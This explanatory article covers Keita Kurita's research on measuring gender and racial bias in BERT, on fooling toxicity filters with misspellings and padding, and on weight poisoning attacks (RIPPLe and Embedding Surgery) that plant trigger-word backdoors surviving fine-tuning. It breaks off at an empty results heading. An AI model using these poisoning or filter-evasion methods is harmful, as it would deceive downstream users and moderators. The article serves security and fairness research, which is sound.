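# Keita Kurita's research on weight poisoning backdoors and bias in contextual embeddings

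## Keita Kurita and the language models he studied

Keita Kurita was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In 2019 and 2020 he was lead author of three papers on faults in pre-trained language models. These models have already been trained on a large body of general text, and other people download them and adapt them to their own tasks. The main model in all three papers is BERT, which Google released in October 2018.

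Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed the log probability bias score, which measures how much more BERT associates a word such as "programmer" with one group than with another. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, next found that crude misspellings and padding got many abusive comments past toxicity filters, and tested two defences. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, then showed that the publisher of a pre-trained model can hide behaviour in it that survives further training by its users.

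All of his co-authors gave a Carnegie Mellon affiliation. Nidhi Vyas, Ayush Pareek, Alan W Black and Yulia Tsvetkov worked on the bias paper, Anna Belova and Antonios Anastasopoulos on the toxicity paper, and Paul Michel and Graham Neubig, of the university's Language Technologies Institute, on the weight poisoning paper. The teams put the code for all three papers online. The bias paper ended with plans to study how bias affects other tasks, such as text classification, and to find a way to remove it from models like BERT. Kurita's next two papers dealt with attacks on text classifiers, and neither offers a method for removing bias.

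The weight poisoning paper appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. A footnote to Kurita's name on its first page reads, "This paper is dedicated to the memory of Keita, who recently passed away."

The three papers are about bias, robustness and security. None of them contains a position on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), so they are no basis for attributing one to Kurita.

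Kurita also worked on torchtext, a companion library to PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. PyTorch describes torchtext as a package of data processing utilities and popular datasets for natural language. It prepares text for training, for example by splitting it into words and turning the words into numbers. Kurita wrote a tutorial for the library, "Practical Torchtext", with working examples of text classification and word-level language modelling. Torchtext's documentation was thin at the time, so without the tutorial, users had to read much of its code. Kasliwal (2018) used the tutorial's code in a chapter of a programming guide, available online from O'Reilly, which credits Kurita as one of torchtext's top five contributors. The library has since fallen out of favour, and PyTorch's *Text classification with the torchtext library* (2024) now carries a deprecation notice.

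### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "river" at (1, 0), "money" at (0, 1) and "loan" at (0.1, 0.9). The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is their inner product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity of "money" and "loan" is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, while that of "river" and "loan" is 0.11.

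Older systems, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each word a single fixed embedding. The embedding for a word like "bank" therefore falls somewhere between those for "river" and "money" and fits neither sense well. A contextual embedding changes with the sentence, so the one for "bank" can be close to "river" in "she fished from the bank" and close to "money" in "the bank refused the loan".

BERT contains both fixed and contextual embeddings, and the weight poisoning attack edits the fixed kind. These are stored in a lookup table at the input, with one row for each of about 30,000 words and pieces of words. In the smaller of the two versions that Google published, each row holds 768 numbers, so the table accounts for some 23 million of the model's 110 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output). BERT adds numbers to each row to encode the word's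 position. Twelve layers of calculation then revise each word's numbers based on the other words in the text, and the last layer produces the contextual embeddings.

### Learning by filling in blanks

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in missing words, using 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Given "The ___ refused the loan", for example, BERT assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the original word, "bank". The answers are already in the text, so the method needs no human labelling.

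The useful clue in that sentence comes after the blank. OpenAI's first GPT model, released earlier in 2018, read from left to right and would have had only "The" to go on. When a model with many layers reads in both directions, a word can influence its own prediction through the neighbouring words, which makes the task trivial unless the word is hidden.

BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the positions in a text at random. It replaces the word with a special mask symbol at 80% of these, replaces it with a random word at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the remaining 10%. BERT has to predict the original word in every case. In a passage of 100 tokens, that comes to about 12 masks, one or two random words, and one or two unchanged words. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because the mask symbol never appears when the model is in use, and they did not want BERT to depend on it. They also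 trained BERT to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source or came from somewhere else.

BERT is trained to predict missing words. Given "___ is a programmer", it assigns one probability to "he" and another to "she", and both reflect the text it was trained on. The log probability bias score starts from such pairs of probabilities.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and downloaded weights

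Training a model to fill in blanks is useful mainly for what its weights come to encode. This long first round of training is called pre-training. A second, much shorter round, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular task.

To make BERT judge whether a film review is favourable, researchers add a single output layer that turns the 768 numbers BERT produces for a special symbol at the start of the text into a score for each label. With two labels, this layer adds 1,536 new weights to the 110 million pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights on labelled examples. For sentiment, Devlin and colleagues went through about 67,000 labelled examples three times in batches of 32, making roughly 6,300 small adjustments. They reported that anyone starting from the same pre-trained weights could reproduce any result in their paper in at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud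 TPU machines, or in a few hours on a graphics processor.

The results explain why the method spread. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the version of BERT built to match GPT in size averaged 79.6, while GPT averaged 75.1. The gap was widest, 66.4 against 56.0, on the task with the fewest training examples, about 2,500. A larger BERT with 340 million weights averaged 82.1. Google published the weights along with the code, so a small team with a few thousand labelled sentences could get most of the benefit with an afternoon's computing.

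In the weight poisoning paper, Kurita and colleagues wrote that practitioners download weights from a public source because pre-training is computationally prohibitive. Companies were already using fine-tuned models in their products, and the paper cites Google's account of BERT in its search engine and an account by the legal research company Casetext of its use of AI. But a BERT download is a file of 110 million numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with a given sentence, so the user has to trust whoever posted the file. People learned long ago to be careful about this with ordinary software, and Kurita and colleagues ask whether model weights call for the same care.

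### Loss and gradient

In both rounds, training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Consider a classifier with a single weight, *w*, attached to the word "great". It gives any review that contains the word a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of being favourable. With *w* at 0 the probability is 0.5, and if the review is in fact favourable the loss is 0.69. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and here it is −0.5. The minus sign means that raising *w* will lower the loss. Training moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a setting called the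 learning rate:

new *w* = old *w* − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 1, *w* goes from 0 to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. Training repeats this with other examples until the loss stops falling.

For BERT, the gradient is a list of 110 million such slopes, one for each weight. When Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the GLUE tasks, they chose among learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005. Rates this small change the weights only slightly, so much of what BERT learned in pre-training remains.

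A gradient step that lowers one loss can raise another, since both depend on the same weights. This makes the attack harder, because the hidden behaviour has to last through somebody else's fine-tuning. But if a word does not occur in a review, changing that word's row in BERT's lookup table cannot change the loss on that review, so the gradient for the row is zero. Kurita and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning to alter the embeddings of rare words very little, which helps the attacker.

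### Changing the input and changing the model

The toxicity paper and the weight poisoning paper describe attacks that can look the same from outside, because in both an odd string of characters makes a classifier give the wrong label. In the toxicity paper the attacker alters only the input text, while in the weight poisoning paper the attacker has also altered the model's weights.

An adversarial example is an altered input to an unaltered model. The toxicity paper's simplest illustration is a user who types "s\*ut up" for "shut up". A human reader understands this, but a filter that learned to react to the normal spelling may let it through. Kurita and colleagues designed their attacks to require no knowledge of how the filter works, because people who post abuse are unlikely to have access to its weights or raw scores.

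To plant a backdoor in a model, an attacker chooses a trigger, such as the meaningless string "cf", and adjusts the weights so that any text containing the trigger gets the answer the attacker wants. The model then classifies a scathing film review as favourable if "cf" is added, but still correctly classifies it as unfavourable otherwise. In weight poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model, and the backdoor remains after the victim fine-tunes the model.

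Weight poisoning can look similar to a 2019 attack by Eric Wallace and others, who searched for short phrases that would mislead an unaltered model on a wide range of inputs. Such a phrase behaves much like a trigger. Kurita and colleagues distinguished the two attacks by what stays fixed. Wallace's attack keeps the weights fixed and searches for a phrase, so the attacker has to use whatever phrase works. In weight poisoning, the attacker can choose any phrase, such as the name of a company, and then search for weights that make the model respond to it.

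Adversarial examples and backdoors also differ in how easily a careful user can detect them. Even an honestly built model is weak to adversarial examples, and a tester who tries enough misspellings will find the weakness. A backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the weights earlier, and an ordinary accuracy test will miss it if the test sentences do not contain the trigger. The attacker in the weight poisoning paper wants the poisoned model to do as well as a clean one on normal text, so that the victim has no reason for suspicion.

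BERT acquired the bias that Kurita measured in 2019 from books and Wikipedia during normal training, without tampering of either kind. The bias appears in response to ordinary sentences.

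## Measuring gender and racial bias in BERT, and how the measure has fared

Researchers were testing language models for social bias before BERT existed, and their tools assumed that each word had one fixed embedding. One of the best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words and family words. For each target word *t*, the test computes

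*s*(*t*) = mean similarity of *t* to the career words − mean similarity of *t* to the family words

where similarity means cosine similarity. If *s* is higher on average for male names than for female names, the embeddings place men closer to careers. The gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of *s*, is the effect size. To get a p-value, researchers shuffle the names between the two groups and count how often the shuffled groups differ by more than the real ones. The word lists come from experiments with the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect such associations in people.

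WEAT needs one embedding per word, which GloVe provides. With BERT, the researcher has to choose a sentence containing the word and which of BERT's outputs to use, and both choices affect the result. In 2019, Chandler May and others applied WEAT to sentence embeddings from BERT and ELMo, another contextual model. They found no clear sign of bias, and their p-values for gender varied widely.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) later examined how much the choice of sentence affects the results. They ran a WEAT-style test on BERT with 20 random subsets of professions, using sentences meant to add no meaning of their own, such as "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person". The test ought to find the same subsets most biased whichever neutral sentence is used. But when they used the embedding of the special symbol at the start of the text, results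 from different sentences often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. Using the embedding of the target word itself gave steadier results.

### The log probability bias score

Kurita and colleagues presented their alternative at the First Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, in Florence in August 2019. It uses no embeddings, only the probabilities BERT assigns to masked words. The method has four steps:

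1. Write a template sentence with a place for a group word (the target) and an attribute, such as "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]".
2. Fill in the attribute, mask the target, and record the probability BERT gives the target word. This is *p*_tgt.
3. Mask the attribute as well, and record the probability of the same target word. This is *p*_prior.
4. Compute log(*p*_tgt / *p*_prior).

The log probability bias score is the result for one group word minus the result for the other. Here is an example with invented numbers. For "[MASK] is a programmer", suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.06. For "[MASK] is a [MASK]", it gives "he" 0.20 and "she" 0.10 in the first blank. Then

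score = ln(0.30 / 0.20) − ln(0.06 / 0.10) = ln 1.5 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.92

A positive score means that BERT associates "programmer" more with men than with women. In this example, "he" is five times as likely as "she" when the job is visible, but already twice as likely when the job is hidden. Dividing five by two removes that existing preference and leaves a factor of 2.5, so the score is its natural logarithm, 0.92.

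Dividing by the prior can make a large difference. Delobelle and colleagues report that BERT fills the blank in "[MASK] is a doctor" with "he" at 62% and "she" at 32%. If BERT also favoured "he" by about two to one with the job hidden, the score for "doctor" would be close to zero. The measure therefore excludes a general tendency to predict "he". In a 2020 study of a Dutch model, Delobelle and other co-authors instead treated the preference for male pronouns itself as the sign of bias, because they expected Dutch profession words to go with one gender anyway.

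### BERT on the WEAT word lists

Kurita and colleagues compared the two methods on five sets of WEAT words. They also ran WEAT on GloVe, using only the words in BERT's vocabulary, to check that the shorter lists still worked. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk for results significant at p < 0.01.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | New score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.54\* | 0.67 | 0.87\* |
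| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89\* |
| Male and female, career and family | 1.81\* | 0.50 | 1.13\* |
| Male and female, maths and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85\* |
| Male and female, science and arts | 1.25\* | 0.88 | 0.96\* |

The new score was significant in all five tests, while WEAT applied to BERT was significant in none. Kurita and colleagues concluded that either WEAT is a poor measure of bias in BERT or the method of extracting the embeddings needs more work. Later results from Delobelle and colleagues lend some support to the second possibility.

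The comparison with WEAT is not straightforward. On race, WEAT gave BERT a larger effect size than the new test did, 1.00 against 0.89, and the results differ only in significance. Significance depends on how many words there are to shuffle, and WEAT shuffles the target words while the new test shuffles the attributes. BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African American names, and the method required name lists of equal length, so WEAT had ten names to shuffle. Ten names split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so a p-value below 0.01 requires the real split to be among the two or three most extreme. WEAT's race result for GloVe was not significant either, with almost the same effect size as for BERT, so the race test is no evidence that contextual embeddings are the problem. The GloVe result for maths and arts was also not significant. That leaves three tests on which WEAT found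 a significant result for GloVe but not for BERT.

The two methods also used different target words. Many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical, which lowered the probabilities and made them erratic, so Kurita and colleagues switched to common words for the new score: "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women" for gender, and "black" and "white" for race, as in "black people are ___". This was sensible, but it means that the new score tests race with phrases such as "black people", while WEAT tests it with individual first names. Running WEAT on the new words too would have shown how much of the improvement came from the score.

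None of this undermines the finding that BERT's predictions contain these associations, which rests on the new score alone.

### Pronouns that refer to nobody

Kurita and colleagues tested whether the bias affects a practical task, pronoun resolution, in which a model works out whom a pronoun refers to. They used GAP, a dataset of ambiguous Wikipedia passages. Each passage names two people, and the pronoun refers to one of them or to neither. Their classifier was a small neural network that took BERT's embeddings of the pronoun and the two names as input.

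The training set had 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns. Of these, 10.3% of the male pronouns and 9.8% of the female ones referred to neither person. The classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 11.5% for male pronouns and 13.9% for female ones (p = 0.007), although the training data differed slightly in the opposite direction. Because the training set was balanced, Kurita and colleagues attributed the difference to BERT.

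They then tested whether the log probability bias score could predict this behaviour. They extracted 20 topics from the passages, scored each topic's most prominent words with the template "men [or women] are interested in ___", and combined these scores into one for each passage. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between how strongly a passage leaned male and the probability of "neither" for a female pronoun was 0.207.

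The correlation of 0.207 between the score and the rankings is weak, although the paper's introduction calls them "highly correlated". Squaring it gives 0.043, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the rankings. The p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ shows only that the correlation is very unlikely to be zero, and a correlation this weak reaches that level with about 1,000 passages. Without the same figure for male pronouns, we also can't rule out that passages on male-leaning topics are harder for pronouns of either gender.

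### Job titles, skills and character traits

Kurita and colleagues were also concerned about hiring software built on BERT. They scored the job titles in the 1,000 best-paid entries of a Maryland county's salary records, 17,649 technology skills, and 234 positive and 292 negative character traits. BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles, 84.0% of the skills, 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative traits more strongly with "he" than with "she".

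They took this as proof that BERT strongly prefers male pronouns. But the trait results make it harder to read the score as a measure of stereotypes. A stereotype should tie some adjectives to men and others to women, yet positive and negative traits were associated with men at almost the same rate. Something besides the meaning of the words seems to contribute to the score.

A distorted prior could plausibly explain why most words on a list lean male. If BERT's probabilities were all consistent with one another, the prior for "he" would be an average over every word that could fill the second blank, weighted by how likely each word is. Words that lean female would then have to balance those that lean male. When four in five words on a list lean male, either the list is unlike what BERT predicts for the blank, or the mask symbol is distorting the prior. A result from Delobelle and colleagues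 points to the mask. They measured how far BERT's predictions for a gap differed from its predictions in "This is the ___". The distance was 0.17 for "The ___ is a person" and 0.83 for "The ___ is a [MASK]".

The share of words in a single list that lean male means little without another list to compare it with, and Kurita and colleagues did not score any low-paid jobs. Their tests on the WEAT lists are more reliable because they compare the gender lean of career words with that of family words, so any lean common to both cancels out.

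### Professions and nationalities

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) made the missing comparison for jobs in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*. From US labour statistics they chose 20 professions in which at least 88% of workers were women, 20 in which at most 3.3% were, and 20 with a roughly even split. They combined these professions with five templates and 18 person words, such as "my mother", to make 5,400 English sentences. The average score for male words minus the average for female words was −1.18 for the mostly female professions, 0.99 for the mostly male ones and 0.40 for the balanced ones. The sign changed with the workforce, so the score reflects more than a general male lean. The balanced professions still leaned male, which Bartl and colleagues attributed to a cultural default that a worker is a man.

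They also fine-tuned BERT on a copy of GAP in which they had swapped the genders. The gaps shrank to −0.50, 0.08 and −0.13.

The method failed in German. The gap was between −0.68 and −0.78 for all three groups of professions, regardless of who does the work in reality. German has separate words for a male and a female firefighter, for example, so the job title reveals the gender of the masked word and the score measures grammar instead of bias.

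Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, extended the score to more than two groups. Their Categorical Bias score is the variance of log(*p*_tgt / *p*_prior) across 30 countries or ethnic groups, averaged over ten templates and 70 attributes. They describe the two-group case as equivalent to Kurita's measure, but the variance keeps only the size of the difference between the groups, not its direction. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so scores of 0.92 and −0.92 both become 0.21.

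Ahn and Oh used this method to compare versions of BERT trained on different languages. For "A person from [MASK] is an enemy", the English model's top answers after correcting for the prior were America, Iraq and Syria, while the Korean model's were Japan, Israel and Vietnam. The overall scores are harder to interpret. English BERT scored 0.81 and Korean BERT 15.29, while a multilingual BERT scored 392.89 on Korean. A variance of 393 means the ratios typically differ by factors of hundreds of millions. Ahn and Oh link the high figures to the multilingual model's known weakness in languages with less training text. Their rule for names that BERT splits into several pieces probably also contributes, because it multiplies the probabilities of the pieces together.

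### How much the wording matters

Delobelle and colleagues compared templates using an embedding-based test, so their figures do not apply directly to Kurita's score. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, did use Kurita's score, log(*p*_tgt / *p*_prior), on seven masked language models, with 94 pairs of gendered words and nine groups of positive traits. On the larger version of BERT, whether the score showed bias depended on the template. Plain templates such as "my mother is cautious" gave male leans of 1.05 to 2.50, while templates containing the word "personality", such as "she is known for her cautious personality", gave scores between −0.32 and 0.33, which amounts to no bias.

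Their remedy is a statistical model that treats the template and the trait word as sources of random variation, gives more weight to sentences that are more probable under the language model, and estimates how much of the variation gender explains. On the sentences from Bartl and colleagues, it gave gaps of −0.83, 1.00 and 0.41, close to the original gaps except for the women's professions. Gender explained 24%, 50% and 13% of the variation, respectively. They did not rerun the 2019 paper's tests because they considered its dataset too small.

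Shrestha and colleagues also found a puzzling result with positive and negative traits. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, associated most positive traits more with women. When they added the opposite of each trait and reversed the sign of its score, the bias practically disappeared in eight of the nine groups. This would happen if the negative traits leaned towards women too, but Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to the negative sentences being more ordinary to the model and so carrying more weight. Under either explanation, a study that scores only positive traits can find a bias that disappears when negative traits are included.

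### Whether the score predicts behaviour in applications

A bias score for a pre-trained model is most useful if it predicts how applications built on that model will behave. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others reported in 2021 that such scores do not correlate with bias in applications, but they studied fixed embeddings. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested a version of Kurita's score. Across 19 language models, they correlated the score's variation between gender, racial or religious groups with the variation in four application measures, two of toxicity detection and two of the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated.

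A good predictor would have high positive correlations throughout. The correlations for Kurita's score ranged from −0.28 to 0.54 for gender and from −0.37 to 0.73 for race. For religion, all four were negative, between −0.37 and −0.58, so models that looked fairer on the score tended to look less fair in use. Outside religion, the score had more significant positive correlations than CEAT, which extends WEAT to contextual embeddings.

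Part of the problem may be that the measures captured different things. Kurita's score used pleasant and unpleasant words, while three of the four application measures concerned toxicity. When Cao and colleagues gave CEAT toxic words instead, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. They made this change only for CEAT, so their study doesn't show how much it would have improved the correlation for Kurita's score.

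Delobelle and colleagues included the log probability bias score in a comparison of five models, which they applied to profession prediction and pronoun resolution. Across all the measures, they found no tangible evidence that bias inside a model relates to bias in its applications, though five models are few for estimating a correlation. They mainly advise testing the application for bias. For testing the model itself, they recommend the log probability bias score or a similar template method called DisCo, because neither requires a choice of embedding.

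### Masks, and models that write from left to right

Some critics object to using blanks at all. *The SAME score* (2022) notes that Kurita's measure works only on masked language models, whereas cosine-based tests work on any embeddings. According to Delobelle and colleagues, Masahiro Kaneko and Danushka Bollegala argued against mask symbols in bias tests because they do not occur in real applications. Kaneko and Bollegala proposed a replacement for CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares a model's probabilities for a stereotyped sentence and an altered version of it. Their objection applies at least as strongly to Kurita's score, which takes one of its two probabilities from a sentence with two masks.

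The score is still used for BERT-like models. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness tools, includes it along with the Categorical Bias score. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) uses related masked-word probabilities and masks both the gendered word and the occupation.

Most current language models generate text from left to right and have no mask symbol, so the 2019 procedure cannot run on them as written. It does have a close counterpart. If a model's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule makes the log probability bias score equal to

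ln [ P("programmer" after "he is a") / P("programmer" after "she is a") ]

In the invented example, "programmer" would be 2.5 times as likely after "he is a" as after "she is a", and the natural log of 2.5 is again 0.92. A left-to-right model gives both probabilities directly, and the prior cancels out. Cao and colleagues predicted the attribute from the group word in this way, and their 19 models included the left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) used a different method for next-word prediction, putting a neutral word in place of the mask.

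Recent work more often compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so the results again depend on how probable the words were to begin with. Shrestha and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model from Meta, and found no bias between men and women, but a medium to large one against people described with newer pronouns such as "xe". A rare word makes any sentence less probable, whatever trait comes with it, and Kurita's measure used the prior to remove this effect. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model's poor handling of these pronouns may explain the result. *EuroGEST* (2025) tests generative models in many European languages. It compares a model's preference for the masculine version of stereotypically masculine sentences with its preference for the masculine version of stereotypically feminine ones, so a general preference for the masculine cancels out.

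Two 2026 studies also score pairs of sentences, counting how often a model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers eight models, both masked and left-to-right, and adds a graded score because a count ignores how strong each preference is. *AmchiBias* (2026) tests stereotypes about groups in Goa, in English and Konkani. A score near 50% normally means no bias, but a model with little ability in Konkani would also score about 50%, so the study separately checks whether each model can distinguish meaningful sentences from nonsense.

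## From fooling toxicity filters to poisoning model weights

Kurita's second paper, from December 2019, tested how easily people could get abuse past an automatic filter. Kurita and colleagues chose which words to disguise by training a simple classifier on 1.8 million labelled comments and taking the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity. In the test comments they scrambled the inner letters of these words, swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, or substituted a similarly spelled word. They also padded each comment by repeating harmless phrases from it. Ten people rated a sample of 200 comments, and their toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between the altered and original versions.

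BERT's recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was much lower on the altered text. It fell from 0.914 to about 0.60 (one table gives 0.597, another 0.604) on Jigsaw 2018, a set of Wikipedia comments, and from 0.721 to 0.342 on OffensEval, a set of tweets.

One defence was to alter the training comments in the same way. This raised BERT's recall on altered text to 0.765 on Jigsaw and 0.446 on OffensEval, but slightly worsened its overall performance on normal text. It also requires the defender to guess which words attackers will disguise. The other defence, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder, is a neural network that learns to recover the original word from the altered spelling and the words around it, and it does not need the attacker's word list. On Jigsaw, a filter built on it handled altered spellings better than BERT (recall of 0.642 against 0.608) but padding worse (0.810 against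 0.882). Because the two models had different weaknesses, averaging their probabilities worked best. With training on altered text, the pair reached 0.799 on Jigsaw and 0.604 on OffensEval, although the autoencoder alone already reached 0.596 on OffensEval.

Filters remained easy to fool. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov et al., 2023) reports that ToxicTrap, an attack that makes small changes to individual words, succeeded in over 98% of attempts on filters that assign several labels at once. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), an attack that needs access to the model's gradients changed the verdict on 33% to 69% of test texts, depending on the filter. Switching off one of a filter's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, corrected up to 70% of these errors.

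How much training on altered text lowers a filter's accuracy seems to depend on the data. It lowered the accuracy of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's Jigsaw filters on normal comments by 6 to 11 points, but didn't lower the accuracy of their filters for machine-written text. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) also reports no loss. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several detectors, as the 2019 paper did, and also averages their predictions over a large language model's rewordings of the comment.

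### Who attacks whom

In the 2020 paper, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model before the victim fine-tunes it. The attacker might spread the poisoned copy by posing as a mirror of the official download or by offering a version specialised for some field. Kurita and colleagues list content filters, fraud detection, essay grading, and legal and medical document filtering among the uses at risk.

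In 2017, Tianyu Gu and others had shown how to plant a backdoor in a finished model, in an attack called BadNets. In weight poisoning, the backdoor also has to survive the victim's fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's learning rate or other training settings, only that the victim uses some form of gradient descent. The attacker does have to know the task, because planting the backdoor requires labelled examples of it. The paper considers two possibilities for where these examples come from:

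- **Full data knowledge.** The attacker has the same dataset the victim will use. This is realistic if the dataset is public, or if the attacker can collect much the same data from public sources. It also shows roughly how well the attack can work at best.
- **Domain shift.** The attacker has only a similar dataset from another domain, such as restaurant reviews when the victim will train on film reviews.

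### A problem with two levels

Let θ stand for all the weights of the model. The poisoning loss, L_P, is low when the model puts text containing the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. The fine-tuning loss, L_FT, is the one the victim will minimise. If FT(θ) stands for the weights after the victim has fine-tuned θ, the attacker wants to publish

θ_P = the θ that minimises L_P(FT(θ))

The attacker wants the weights with the lowest poisoning loss, but must measure that loss after the victim has fine-tuned them by minimising a separate loss, L_FT. This is a bi-level optimisation problem, which ordinary gradient descent cannot solve directly. Testing a single candidate θ exactly would mean running the victim's whole fine-tuning, about 6,300 steps on the sentiment data. To improve θ by gradient descent, the attacker would also need to know how the outcome of all those steps depends on the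 starting weights.

A simple way around this is to ignore the victim's fine-tuning and train the model on poisoned examples, minimising L_P(θ). Kurita and colleagues used this as their baseline and called it BadNet, after the 2017 attack. It can fail because fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor, or because the poisoning damages what the model learned in pre-training, so that the model does badly on normal text.

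### The RIPPLe penalty

Both failures arise when the two losses pull the weights in different directions. Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, or RIPPLe, estimates this conflict from a single step of fine-tuning.

Let g_P be the gradient of the poisoning loss, g_FT the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and η the learning rate. One fine-tuning step moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_FT. A small move in one weight changes the poisoning loss by about the size of the move times that weight's entry in g_P. Adding this up over all the weights gives

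change in L_P ≈ −η (g_P · g_FT)

where the dot stands for the inner product. The error in this estimate is proportional to η², so it is small when the learning rate is small.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a poisoning gradient of (1, −2), a fine-tuning gradient of (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients' inner product is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1, so a fine-tuning step raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. The step lowers both weights by 0.1, which reduces the poisoning loss by about 0.1 through the first weight but increases it by about 0.2 through the second.

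If the fine-tuning gradient is (3, 1), the inner product is 3 − 2 = 1 and the poisoning loss falls by about 0.1, so the victim's fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor.

RIPPLe adds a penalty for the harmful case, so the attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −g_P · g_FT)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first example the penalty is λ × 1, and in the second it is zero. The penalty therefore discourages weights at which the two losses conflict, but gives no extra credit for weights at which they agree. An attacker without the victim's data calculates g_FT on the similar dataset instead.

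Minimising the penalty exactly would require calculating how both gradients change as the weights change. Kurita and colleagues instead treated g_FT as a constant, and reported that this simplification did not worsen results in preliminary tests.

The derivation covers only the first fine-tuning step from the weights the attacker publishes. After thousands of steps, the weights and both gradients will be different, and the formula doesn't guarantee that a step that lowers one loss won't raise the other. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalty protects the backdoor through a full round of fine-tuning.

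### Embedding Surgery

RIPPLe could be used on any neural network trained by gradient descent. Kurita and colleagues added a second technique that is specific to language, Embedding Surgery, which edits the trigger's row in BERT's table of input embeddings. It has three steps:

1. Find ten words strongly associated with the attacker's chosen class.
2. Average their embeddings, taken from a copy of the model fine-tuned on clean data.
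3. Put this average in place of the embedding of each trigger word.

The attacker then runs RIPPLe from this starting point. The paper calls the combination RIPPLES.

To find the ten words, Kurita and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for how strongly it indicates the chosen class. Some words indicate the class only in one domain, so when the attacker's data came from a different domain, they favoured common words, which they expected to be more general. To do this, they divided each word's weight by the logarithm of its inverse document frequency, which is larger for rarer words. Suppose two words each have a weight of 2 in a set of 10,000 reviews, one with a frequency of 999 and the other 9. The formula adds one to each frequency, so the common word scores 2 / ln(10,000 / 1,000) = 0.87 and the rare one scores 2 / ln(10,000 / 10) = 0.29.

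The sentiment lists are mostly predictable. The list from IMDb film reviews includes "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", but the list from Yelp begins with "delicious", which is of little use for judging films. The spam lists are less predictable. Kurita and colleagues took their spam data from the emails of the energy company Enron, and the words for genuine mail include "vince", "louise" and "2001". The substitute dataset, Lingspam, gave "language" and "linguistics". These words identify the mail of a particular group of people better than they identify genuine mail in general.

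Rare words suit this method because fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings, so the replacement embedding stays close to what the attacker set. Fine-tuning does change the layers above, but a sentiment classifier will learn to treat words like "great" as favourable, which plausibly helps a trigger with a similar embedding. A common word such as "the" would be a poor trigger because fine-tuning would overwrite its embedding and the victim would notice the backdoor activating in ordinary text.

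### Results at the default settings

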